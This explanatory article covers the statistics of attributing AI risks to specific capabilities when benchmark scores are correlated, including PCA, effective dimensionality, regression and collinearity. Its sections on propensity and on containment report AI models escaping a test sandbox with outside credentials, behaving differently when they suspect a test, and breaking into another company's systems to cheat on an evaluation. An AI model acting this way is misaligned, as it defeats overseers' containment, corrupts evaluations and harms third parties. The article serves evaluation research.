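# Attributing AI Risks to Individual Capabilities When Benchmark Scores Are Correlated

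## What it means to attribute a risk to a capability

Attributing a risk to a capability means saying which of an AI model's abilities accounts for a harm that the model has caused or could cause. People who test AI models do this often. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, for example, its testers will want to know whether it succeeded because of its programming skill, its knowledge of computer security or its ability to stick to a long plan. The answer affects which skills the developer monitors during training and which requests it blocks. These explanations are hard to separate because models that program well usually also know a lot about security and plan well. The models that break in therefore tend to be better at nearly everything.

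### Basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to measure a capability. A *capability* is something the model is able to do, which testers can only infer from its performance. A score can understate the capability if the prompt is poor or the model lacks a tool it needs, and can overstate it if test answers leaked into the training data.

*Propensity* is how readily a model does something it is able to do. Almost any current chatbot can write a convincing lie about its own work, but testers have to measure separately how often it does.

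An *observed risk* is a harmful outcome or behaviour that somebody has measured, in a test, a study or the world, and wants to explain. How large the risk appears can depend on what was measured. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports two results on whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, one based on written protocols and the other on laboratory work. In the first study, non-experts using a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the second, a trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage laboratory procedure.

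A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. CSIS distinguishes it from an ordinary benchmark because the evaluator has to measure what the model adds to the tools a particular attacker already has. One of Anthropic's biology exercises for its Claude models was of this kind. In the results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. The same graders had never rated a report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved people a lot of time but did not get them to a plan that looked workable. In practice, the two kinds of test overlap, since many dangerous-capability evaluations are simply benchmarks on a dangerous subject.

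### Models as data points

The statistical way to attribute a risk to a capability is to measure the risk and benchmark scores for a number of models, then see which scores correlate with the risk. In most of these analyses, each model is one data point. A medical study can recruit ten thousand patients, but there are perhaps a few dozen AI models worth including, and where the risk is expensive to measure, researchers may have measured it for only five or ten of them.

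Those models are also not independent of one another. Models from one developer share training data and methods, and often derive largely from the same earlier models, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated models would. Models from different developers may also be related. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says that others train models on Claude's outputs without permission at industrial scale. The scores can also differ in what they measure. In the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, each developer's result on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, comes from its own set of tasks, so those results are not strictly comparable.

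Correlation is the tendency of two measurements to move together, and analysts express it as a number, *r*, between −1 and 1. To compute it, they measure how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread around an average) each model lies above or below the average on both measurements, multiply each model's two distances together, and average the products. If the models that beat the average on one benchmark mostly beat it on the other, the products are mostly positive and *r* is close to 1. If high scores on one go with low scores on the other, *r* approaches −1. An *r* near 0 means a straight line through the points doesn't help predict one measurement from the other.

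Two scores can rise together without either ability improving the other. The most common reason is a shared cause, and for AI models the obvious candidate is the scale of training, meaning how much computing power and data the developer used. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that more computing power in initial training continues to improve capabilities, as do refinements that developers apply afterwards. Training a bigger model can therefore make it better at both programming and reading charts. Statisticians would call training scale a *confounder* if it also affected the risk, because it would then make the score and the risk move together whether or not one influenced the other.

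Anthropic's table shows this pattern. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2 of its top models, scores rose on all 14 benchmarks, which cover programming, office work, cybersecurity, protein design, simulated robotics and other areas. The smallest gain was under 5 percentage points and the largest, in robotics, was 37. Companies choose which benchmarks to publish, so the table probably overstates the trend, but it gives a fair idea of how hard it is to attribute a risk to one capability. If version 5.2 turned out to be more dangerous than 5.1 in some respect, the gain on any of the 14 benchmarks could be offered as the explanation.

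The overlap is partial. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 at automating business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%, but trailed it on every other benchmark in the table for which it had a score. Bengio and colleagues call capabilities "jagged" because a leading system may answer expert-level science questions correctly and still fail to count the objects in a picture. An analyst who wants to attribute a risk to one capability has to rely on such irregularities, and has to measure how many there are.

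### Four claims in one sentence

"This capability accounts for the risk" can mean at least four things:

1. The capability's score predicts the risk. Knowing the score, an analyst can guess better than chance which models will show the harm.
2. The capability explains a share of the variation between models. Some models show more of the harm than others, and differences in the score match part of that spread.
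3. Changing the capability would change the risk. If the developer removed it and left the rest of the model alone, the harm would become rarer or milder.
4. A safeguard should target the capability. Limiting it, or limiting access to it, is a good use of effort.

People move from the first of these to the last without noticing, and an example from outside AI shows why that is a mistake. Suppose a group of children between two and ten have access to a bottle of pills with a child-resistant cap, and the risk is that a child opens it. Shoe size predicts this rather well, because the children with the biggest feet are mostly the oldest. Suppose the correlation between shoe size and success at opening the bottle is 0.8. With a single predictor, the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so a statistician could correctly report that shoe size explains 64% of the variation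 in bottle-opening. "Explains", in this technical sense, means only that differences in shoe size correspond to differences in bottle-opening. Putting a four-year-old in bigger shoes would not help the child open the bottle, because older children succeed more often due to their stronger hands and better understanding of how caps work.

The third and fourth claims can also each be true without the other. Grip strength presumably helps a child open the bottle, so weakening the child's hands would reduce the risk, but no parent would consider doing that. Parents lock the cupboard instead, which leaves the child's abilities unchanged. They could also sensibly use shoe size as a sign that it is time for a lock, even though bigger feet don't cause the risk.

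A mathematics benchmark could correlate with hacking ability without measuring anything that contributes to it, as shoe size does with the ability to open pill bottles, or it could measure something that does contribute, as grip strength does. The scores alone can't show which is true. In 2026, people disputed why Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was skilled at exploiting software flaws, and the rival explanations included general progress and heavy spending. To support the claim that a capability contributes to a risk, researchers generally have to change the capability and measure the risk again, as a few experiments have done.

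Developers can, to some extent, change one ability without changing related ones. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic, while training its 5.2 models, held back certain skills that could speed up AI research, such as optimising the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic says those skills stayed roughly level with those of a sibling model, Claude Opus 5.5, and that the related skill of programming as an autonomous agent did not suffer. If that is right, the correlation between the two skills reflects how developers usually train models rather than a fixed property of the skills.

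### What else goes into a risk

Even when a capability is causally linked to a risk, much of the risk depends on other factors, most clearly propensity, which is how willing the model is to use the capability. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Mythos 5.2 tested better than Mythos 5.1 at finding security flaws. A model that became better at hacking is unlikely to have become worse at escaping, so the newer model was probably less willing to escape.

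Three of these models have both an escape rate and a score on CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's test of how many published software vulnerabilities a model can find again.

| Model | CVE Rediscovery | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.3% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 (safeguards off for CVE Rediscovery) | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% | 3.1% |

The correlation is about −0.71, but three data points are too few to attribute better behaviour to skill at finding vulnerabilities. With three points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that far from zero about half the time, under the usual assumption that the data are normally distributed. And all three models come from one company, which was presumably also working on their behaviour between releases.

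Some of the fall in escapes from 39% to 3.1% may also be due to Mythos 5.2 behaving better when it detects a test. Its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its conduct outside tests harder to predict. Bengio and colleagues report that models across the field have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

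In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in required both a capability (skill at exploiting software) and a propensity (readiness to cheat). OpenAI's containment also had a flaw. Attributing the whole incident to "cyber capability" is partly right, but it omits the propensity and the containment flaw, both of which OpenAI could have changed.

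The risk also depends on the attacker, where there is one. Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and an attacker's money, expertise, equipment and contacts to a ladder that reaches part of the way. AI adds rungs. Good advice on fixing a failed experiment may be the missing rung for a trained team with a laboratory, but it brings a novice with no laboratory no closer to the gate. On this view, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a plausible route to harm, so the same benchmark score can correspond to very different risks. These factors therefore behave more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added, and if any one of them is near zero, the others hardly matter.

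### One model with two sets of safeguards

Two Anthropic products offer something close to a natural test of this. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, and automatic classifiers block its use for most biology research and for high-risk cybersecurity work, such as penetration testing (trial break-ins) and writing exploits. In most applications, a weaker model answers the blocked requests instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards. Organisations in security or biomedical research must apply for it through a verification programme, but business customers can also use it inside a code-scanning product.

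If two products have the same underlying capabilities but different safeguards and access, an attacker who asks each one for a working exploit should get different results. The difference in risk between the products must come entirely from safeguards and access, since their capabilities are the same.

Either Mythos or Fable could lead to more real misuse. Mythos will do more for a malicious user, but Anthropic has vetted most of its users, whereas anyone with a subscription can try to get round Fable's classifiers. The published scores don't measure the gap between the two products. Anthropic gives figures for both on only one benchmark, a test of scientific research work, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For cybersecurity, the table gives only the Mythos figures. A cybersecurity score for Fable with its safeguards on would partly be a score for Opus 4.8, because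 benchmarks measure a model together with anything its developer has added around it.

Comparing successive versions of a model does not isolate the effect of capability either. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 had. Anthropic maintains that the new safeguards are just as robust, in which case most of the blocks they eliminated were false alarms. Still, if 5.2 were misused more than 5.1, the increase could be due to the more capable model or the more permissive filter, since both were released on the same day.

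The risk from two systems can depend on a capability that does not explain why their risks differ. If a data set of models lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as separate rows, for most purposes it counts one model twice. Their underlying hacking skill is identical, so it explains none of the difference in risk between them. But if Anthropic removed that skill from the underlying model, neither product could supply it to an attacker, with or without the classifiers.

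## How much benchmark scores overlap

To attribute a risk to one capability, an analyst needs models that are good at one thing and poor at another, and there aren't many. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. A rank correlation uses each model's rank on a benchmark instead of its score. Epoch prefers it because scores bunch up near 100% once a benchmark becomes easy, so the relationship between scores on two benchmarks is rarely a straight line.

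A correlation of 0.73 is strong, but two benchmarks with that correlation will still order some models differently. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two benchmarks will put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks.

Benchmark scores correlate only a little less strongly across subjects than within them. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. (Epoch's methods text reverses these two figures, but its shorter summary, *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, confirms the order given here.) At these correlations, two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time within a category and 75% of the time across categories.

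Epoch's figures are rough. Its page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a more complete set of scores from July 2026, covering 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each a model run at a particular reasoning setting). The benchmarks ranged from graduate-level science questions to banking workflows. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

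### Principal component analysis

Twelve benchmarks make 66 pairs, which is too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis summarises them by looking for a few weighted averages that capture most of the differences between models. It works as follows:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each benchmark then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the total variance equals the number of benchmarks.
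2. Give each benchmark a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and compute the weighted sum of scores for every model. Find the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible between models. The result is the first component, and statisticians call its variance an eigenvalue, written λ₁.
3. Find the second component in the same way, but require it to be uncorrelated with the first. Carry on until there are as many components as benchmarks.
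4. Divide each eigenvalue by the total variance to get that component's share.

In the simplest case, every pair of the *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*. The best weights are then equal, and λ₁ is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, λ₁ is 9.69 out of 12, or 81%. Zhu found an actual eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79.4%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation.

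The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the number of benchmarks. With two unrelated benchmarks, each component would explain 50%, so a first component that explains half the variance would not be evidence of overlap. With 39 unrelated benchmarks, each component would explain less than 3%.

If all the weights are positive and similar, the first component is close to a plain average of the scores. Researchers call this component *general capability*. It captures the tendency of models that do well on one benchmark to do well on the rest. The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes between two things psychologists have meant by this idea, the statistical regularity itself and a single underlying ability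 that causes it. Component analysis can establish only the regularity. Whether general capability can explain a risk is a separate question.

A related method, factor analysis, treats each score as a combination of a part shared across benchmarks and a part specific to one, and is meant to model only the shared part. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) above 0.76. Both this analysis and Zhu's used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so this result does not independently confirm Zhu's.

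Analysts often decide how many components to keep using parallel analysis, which involves generating random tables of the same size and seeing how large their components are by chance. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was far above 1.79, the level that the first eigenvalue of random data exceeded only 5% of the time. The second was 0.91, well below the equivalent threshold of 1.57, so by this test the data had one dimension.

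*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the first component explains 95.25% of the variance across 23 tasks and 10 models. But the audit appears to have rescaled each model's scores across tasks rather than each task's scores across models. A component computed that way mainly shows that the same tasks are hard for all the models, which can be true even if the tasks rank the models quite differently.

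### What the first component leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second gave positive weights to tasks in which models act as agents, such as operating a computer or working in a simulated company, and negative weights to two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

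A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. So these Claude models were better agents, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than other models of similar general capability. This roughly matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

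The evidence for this second component is fairly weak. Epoch describes it as borderline significant when compared with random data. Many models also had no score on many benchmarks, so Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of similar models. The Claude models at the top of the list date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may have a different profile.

Claudiness is relevant to why benchmark scores overlap. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. It is some evidence for the contingent world when a developer gets ahead on agent tasks without getting ahead on maths. So is Anthropic's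 report that it held back certain AI research skills in its 5.2 models without harming related programming skills. If the contingent world is closer to the truth, it should be easier to change one capability at a time and see how a risk changes.

Prediction can also reveal structure that parallel analysis misses. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. For the four benchmarks of paid or agent-like work, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would be likely to produce. When Zhu used decision trees instead of linear models, however, the average did better than the three factors.

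Some tests barely overlap with the rest. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models visual puzzles based on Raven's matrices, which involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, that estimate could easily be far off, but it suggests that part of the overlap between benchmarks comes from which ones people choose to run.

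### Effective dimensionality

A first component's share ignores how the remaining variance is distributed. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarise the whole set of components in one number, which they call effective dimensionality (ED):

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

ED is 1 if one component has all the variance and *k* if *k* components share it equally. For two benchmarks with correlation *r*, the formula reduces to 2 / (1 + *r*²), which gives 2 when the benchmarks are uncorrelated, 1.6 when *r* is 0.5 and 1.04 when *r* is 0.96.

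Sha and Zhao applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face ranked openly available models by six scores:

- IFEval, on following instructions
- BBH, a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks
- MATH, on competition mathematics
- GPQA, on graduate-level science
- MuSR, on reasoning through long stories
- MMLU-Pro, on 14 academic subjects

Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an ED of about 1.7. The first component accounted for 75.6% of the variance, which alone limits ED to at most 1 / 0.756², or about 1.75.

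BBH and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96. It stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao tried, including single model families and models of similar size. For the models tested, MMLU-Pro is thus close to being a *redundant benchmark*, one whose scores an analyst could predict almost fully from the other benchmarks in the set. The effects of BBH and MMLU-Pro will be hard to separate in a statistical model that includes both.

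Sha and Zhao also removed one benchmark at a time. Removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of any of the six. But when they recomputed the overall ranking without MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. ED depends mostly on the largest components, so it can stay almost the same even when a third of the models move noticeably. Their conclusion that the other five benchmarks already capture everything MMLU-Pro measures therefore seems too strong.

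A high ED is poor evidence that a benchmark measures many things. The paper calls ED a screening statistic and warns against reading it as a count of abilities. In simulations with pass/fail data, ED was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of dimensions. Treating each task in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as a separate test gave an ED of 29, but only about eight components were larger than chance would produce. When the models were randomly split into two halves, only the first component and, less clearly, the second were similar in both.

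A low ED also doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure the same ability. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that highly correlated tasks may require different abilities that current models happen to have in similar amounts. Similarly, shoe size and the ability to open bottles would be correlated in a sample of young children because both increase with age.

### The same benchmarks on different models

How much two benchmarks' scores overlap depends on the models tested as well as the benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, MATH and MuSR scores had a correlation of about +0.5. In a subset of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. An analyst would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two sets about whether models that are good at math also tend to be good at reasoning through stories.

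Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mainly to model size. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so a set of models with a wide range of sizes will show a positive correlation even if, among models of the same size, those that do better on one benchmark tend to do worse on the other. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups differs from the relationship in the whole.

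Their figures suggest that size is not the main reason. They computed partial correlations, which measure how scores correlate after removing the part of each that size can predict. In the subset, the correlation changed only slightly, from −0.635 to −0.625. Among the 3,502 models on the full leaderboard whose size they could determine, it remained positive at 0.32. The correlation was also positive in each of the seven larger subgroups, some of which they defined by size.

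A more likely explanation is how the 188 models were selected. All had public scores on every subtask, and well-known models were over-represented among them. Suppose a model becomes well known if its two scores add up to at least 100. A well-known model with 30 on MATH must have at least 70 on MuSR, while one with 70 on MATH needs only 30. Selecting models this way can produce a negative correlation where none existed. Sha and Zhao consider both selection and differences in training style as possible explanations, but the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

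Restricting the range of models usually has a milder effect. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated an effective dimensionality of 1.88 for 458 models on the same six benchmarks, and 2.86 for the better half of those models. With 12 benchmarks, it rose from 2.11 for all models to 4.80 for the better half. The gap between weak and strong models accounts for most of the variance when both are included, so removing the weak models gives more weight to the smaller differences between strong ones. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Wang's figure was 7.12 for 49 leading models on 31 more varied benchmarks.

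Release date has a similar effect to model size. Suppose two benchmarks test the same ten models, five from 2020 and five from 2025, and every newer model beats every older one on both. Even if scores on the two benchmarks are unrelated within each generation, the expected rank correlation over all ten models is 0.76, slightly higher than Epoch's median.

Epoch warns that correlations in its data can depend on which models each benchmark covers. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Nearly any benchmark would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

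Researchers have tried to remove these effects by predicting each score from a model's size or release date and analysing what is left over. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for size, using 19 BBH subtasks. Zhu and Krakauer did it for release date.

| Analysis | Removed | Measure of overlap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns, 19 subtasks | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
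| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks, 19 models | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer, same data | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 12 benchmarks, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Overlap fell in each case, but most of it remained. Zhu's drop of 14.9 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Newer models are better partly because developers learned to improve many abilities at once, and the adjustment removes this real progress too. The adjusted figures are most useful for comparing models released at about the same time.

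This is a difficulty for risk studies, which may include only five or ten models. Scores from ten models can't have more than ten dimensions, however many tasks the models attempt, and in practice they have fewer. When Sha and Zhao cut the BigCodeBench data from 153 models to 10, its ED fell from 29 to 7.

### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that general capability rose and then declined as a statistical dimension. He divided models into periods and ran a separate component analysis for each, using five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, programming and science. The first component explained 92% of the variance between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% between April and September 2024. Each period spans only a few months to a year, so the general improvement of models over time should affect these results much less than it affects results from the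 full data.

His explanation is that developers all began by training larger models on more data, which improved everything together, and then diverged, with some specialising in code and others in long chains of reasoning. In the period from September 2024, the first component's share on a four-benchmark set fell to 64%.

The trend is plausible but rests on little data. The 92% and 77% figures come from seven models each, and the 64% figure comes from four. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated, and usually much more. In the periods with enough data for parallel analysis, Krakauer found no second component larger than chance would produce.

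Correlations could also decline because the tests have become easier for the models. As leading models approach full marks, the real differences between their scores shrink and random error makes up more of the variation. This lowers the correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before. Average scores on five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods Krakauer compares.

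Krakauer also reports that, after removing the first component from all 19 models' scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. When the weights are nearly equal, as they were here, removing the first component makes each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. If those scores vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whether or not there are trade-offs between abilities, as Krakauer infers.

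After the adjustment, scores on competition maths and graduate-level science still had a positive correlation of 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science had a correlation of −0.80. This suggests that models of similar general capability differ in whether they are better at hard reasoning or at routine calculation. However, the correlation between competition maths and science fell from 0.92 in the earlier period to 0.13 in the later one.

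Finally, Krakauer argues that the meaning of general capability shifted when he added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, because the weights on the five benchmarks changed. He treated the weights as a direction in space and measured a rotation of 6.4 degrees. Adding most other models rotated the weights less, but this rotation is still small. Its cosine is 0.99, so the old and new weights would give most models nearly the same general score.

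## What regression can separate when benchmarks are correlated

The usual way to separate the effects of overlapping benchmarks is multiple regression, which predicts the risk as a weighted sum of several scores. The weights, called coefficients, are the ones that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Each coefficient estimates how much the risk differs between models that differ on one benchmark but score the same on the others. If two benchmarks rank models almost identically, the data contain few models that differ on one but score the same on the other.

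### An example with two benchmarks

Suppose researchers let 20 models attack a simulated company network and record how often each one breaks in. They also have each model's scores on benchmark A, which tests programming, and benchmark B, which tests computer security knowledge. The correlation between A and B is 0.9, and the break-in rate has a correlation of 0.70 with A and 0.65 with B.

The researchers rescale all three measurements to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the coefficients "standardised". Call them *a* and *b*. The best-fitting values satisfy two equations:

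- *a* + 0.9*b* = 0.70
- 0.9*a* + *b* = 0.65

In the first equation, A's correlation with the risk is A's coefficient plus most of B's, because models with high A scores usually have high B scores too. Subtracting 0.9 times the second equation from the first leaves 0.19*a* = 0.115, so *a* is 0.61 and *b* is 0.11.

Together, the two benchmarks explain 49% of the variation in risk (R² = 0.70*a* + 0.65*b* = 0.49). If neither benchmark were related to the risk, a sample of 20 models would produce a fit this good only about 3 times in 1,000, so the pair clearly predicts break-ins.

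It is tempting to read the coefficients as saying that programming matters nearly six times as much as security knowledge. But each coefficient has a standard error, which is roughly how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the study on new samples of models. For two predictors with correlation *r* and *n* models, it is:

√[(1 − R²) / ((*n* − 3)(1 − *r*²))]

The standard error is √[0.508 / (17 × 0.19)], or 0.40, for both coefficients. The 95% interval for A runs from −0.23 to 1.44, and the one for B from −0.73 to 0.94. Both intervals include zero, so the researchers can't distinguish either coefficient from zero, even though they can be confident that the two benchmarks together predict the risk.

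These results are consistent with each other because, if the estimate for A is too high, the estimate for B is probably too low by a similar amount. The sum of the coefficients is 0.71 with a standard error of 0.18, while their difference is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.77. The data therefore show roughly how much the two benchmarks matter in total, but give almost no information about how to divide that total between them.

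The division is also very sensitive to the correlations that go into it:

| Correlation of A with risk | Correlation of B with risk | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Swapping 0.70 and 0.65 reverses the result, yet a difference that small is well within sampling error. If A and B had the same true correlation with the risk, samples of 20 models would show a gap of 0.05 or more about half the time. In the last row, B's correlation has dropped by only 0.03, but its coefficient has turned negative, which would imply that learning about computer security makes a model worse at breaking into networks.

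### Unique and shared contributions

*Commonality analysis* splits R² into parts to show how much the benchmarks overlap in what they explain, which is hard to see from the coefficients. Used alone, A explains 0.70² = 0.490 of the variation in risk, and B explains 0.65² = 0.4225. Together they explain 0.492.

- A's *unique contribution*, the part that disappears if the researchers drop A, is 0.492 − 0.4225, or 0.070.
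- B's unique contribution is 0.492 − 0.490, or 0.002.
- The *shared contribution*, which either benchmark could account for, is the remaining 0.420.

About 85% of what the regression explains is therefore shared. The regression gives no basis for attributing this part to A, to B or to something both measure. Other methods divide it by a rule that the analyst chooses rather than one derived from the data. Shapley values, for example, would assign totals of 0.28 to A and 0.21 to B.

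*Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* (2012), a guide for psychologists, recommends comparing each predictor's coefficient with the correlation between that predictor and the regression's predictions. That correlation is 0.998 for A and 0.93 for B. B's scores track the predicted risk closely, and B's coefficient is small only because the regression attributes most of the predictive power they share to A. An analyst who saw only B's coefficient of 0.11 might conclude that security knowledge has little to do with break-ins.

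### Partial correlation

Another way to express a unique contribution is a *partial correlation*, which Sha and Zhao used to remove the effect of model size. To find the partial correlation of A with the risk given B, the researchers would:

1. Predict every model's A score from its B score, and keep the errors.
2. Predict every model's break-in rate from its B score, and keep those errors too.
3. Compute the correlation between the two sets of errors.

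The result is 0.35 for A given B and 0.06 for B given A. B predicts 81% of the variation in A, so the 0.35 depends on the other 19%, which comes from models that program better or worse than their security knowledge would predict.

Other AI researchers use the same procedure to remove obvious explanations. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether language models that do well on one unfamiliar test set also do well on others. Models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on everything, and a plain correlation between test sets would mostly reflect that, so the study removes performance on familiar data first and correlates what remains.

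The meaning of a partial correlation depends on what the analyst removed. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages and compared their accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the success rate of attacks meant to make them misbehave. Over the 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation was −0.47, so higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average changed the correlation to −0.03.

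The −0.03 means that when a model was unusually accurate in a particular language, given how good the model was and how hard the language was, it was no safer in that language. It doesn't show that general ability is unrelated to safety, because subtracting each model's average removes all the overall differences between models, including any tendency for more capable ones to be safer. Attributing a risk to a capability generally requires the comparison between models that this adjustment removes.

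### Collinearity and the number of models

Statisticians call correlation among predictors *collinearity* when it is strong enough to make their separate effects hard to estimate. They measure it with the *variance inflation factor* (VIF), which is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² here is the share of one benchmark's variation that the other benchmarks can predict. For A and B, the VIF is 1 / (1 − 0.81), or 5.3. Standard errors grow with the square root of the VIF, so they are 2.3 times what they would be if A and B were uncorrelated and fitted the risk equally well.

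The VIF for a pair of benchmarks is only 2.1 at a correlation of 0.73, the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks, but almost 13 at 0.96, the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro on the Open LLM Leaderboard. With more than two benchmarks, the VIF can be high even if no pair is strongly correlated, because several benchmarks together may predict another one well.

According to *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study*, a common rule of thumb treats a VIF of 10 as a problem, while some statisticians worry at 3. The VIF in the example falls between the two. These thresholds are not much use for attribution, because a high VIF is harmless with enough data, and a low VIF doesn't make estimates from only eight models precise. The standard error already accounts for both the VIF and the amount of data.

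More models would help, but the researchers would need about 92 to estimate the coefficients as precisely as 20 would allow if the benchmarks were uncorrelated. If the correlations stayed exactly as they are, A's coefficient would become statistically significant at 34 models. B's would need about 930, many more than anyone is likely to test when the risk is expensive to measure.

With 34 models, A would become significant and B would not, although the difference between their coefficients would still be less than one standard error. The correct approach is to test that difference, but many people would instead treat A's significance and B's lack of it as proof that A matters more. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe the same mistake in psychology, where researchers argue that a new questionnaire is better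 than an old one because only the new one is significant when both are in the regression.

Many analysts deal with collinearity by dropping one of the benchmarks. If they drop B, the coefficient of A is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.17, which looks like strong evidence that programming skill drives break-ins. Dropping A instead gives B a coefficient of 0.65 (standard error 0.18), which looks like equally strong evidence for security knowledge. Two teams with data on the same 20 models could therefore publish conflicting explanations of the same risk, each supported by a highly significant coefficient.

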